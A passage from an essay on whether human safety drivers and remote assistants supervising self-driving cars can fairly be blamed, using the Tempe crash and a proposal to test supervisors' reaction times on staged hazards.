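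| Time | Could a person in a realistic state of attention respond before the harm? | 2 to 4 seconds if watching, 0.2 seconds after the alert |
| Authority | Could the person stop the robot without asking anyone? | Yes, by braking or steering |
| Training | Had the person practised this kind of failure? | Three weeks of training, which covered people crossing outside crosswalks |

The Tempe job looks fairly good on paper except for the second row. A window of 2 to 4 seconds is enough only for someone who is already looking, and people can't indefinitely watch a machine that rarely fails. To show that a job is fair, a company therefore has to measure what real supervisors can do rather than calculate how long a perfect one would have.

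Staged hazards, on a closed course or in a simulator, could show how often trained staff respond in time when they are several hours into a shift. If 90 out of 100 do, someone who misses a similar hazard on the road has probably fallen short of a reasonable standard. If only 40 do, most careful people would have failed too, and the responsibility lies mainly with the company that relied on them. The standard has to reflect what people can manage when they try, because one based on what they usually do would excuse inattention wherever staff habitually look at their phones.

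The same questions apply to remote assistants, such as the agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. The car was waiting, so the agent should have had enough time, unless the company pressured its staff to answer quickly.

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed cameras that alert the driver and notify a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. A driver who ignores such an alert while sitting next to a colleague has much less excuse than Vasquez had.
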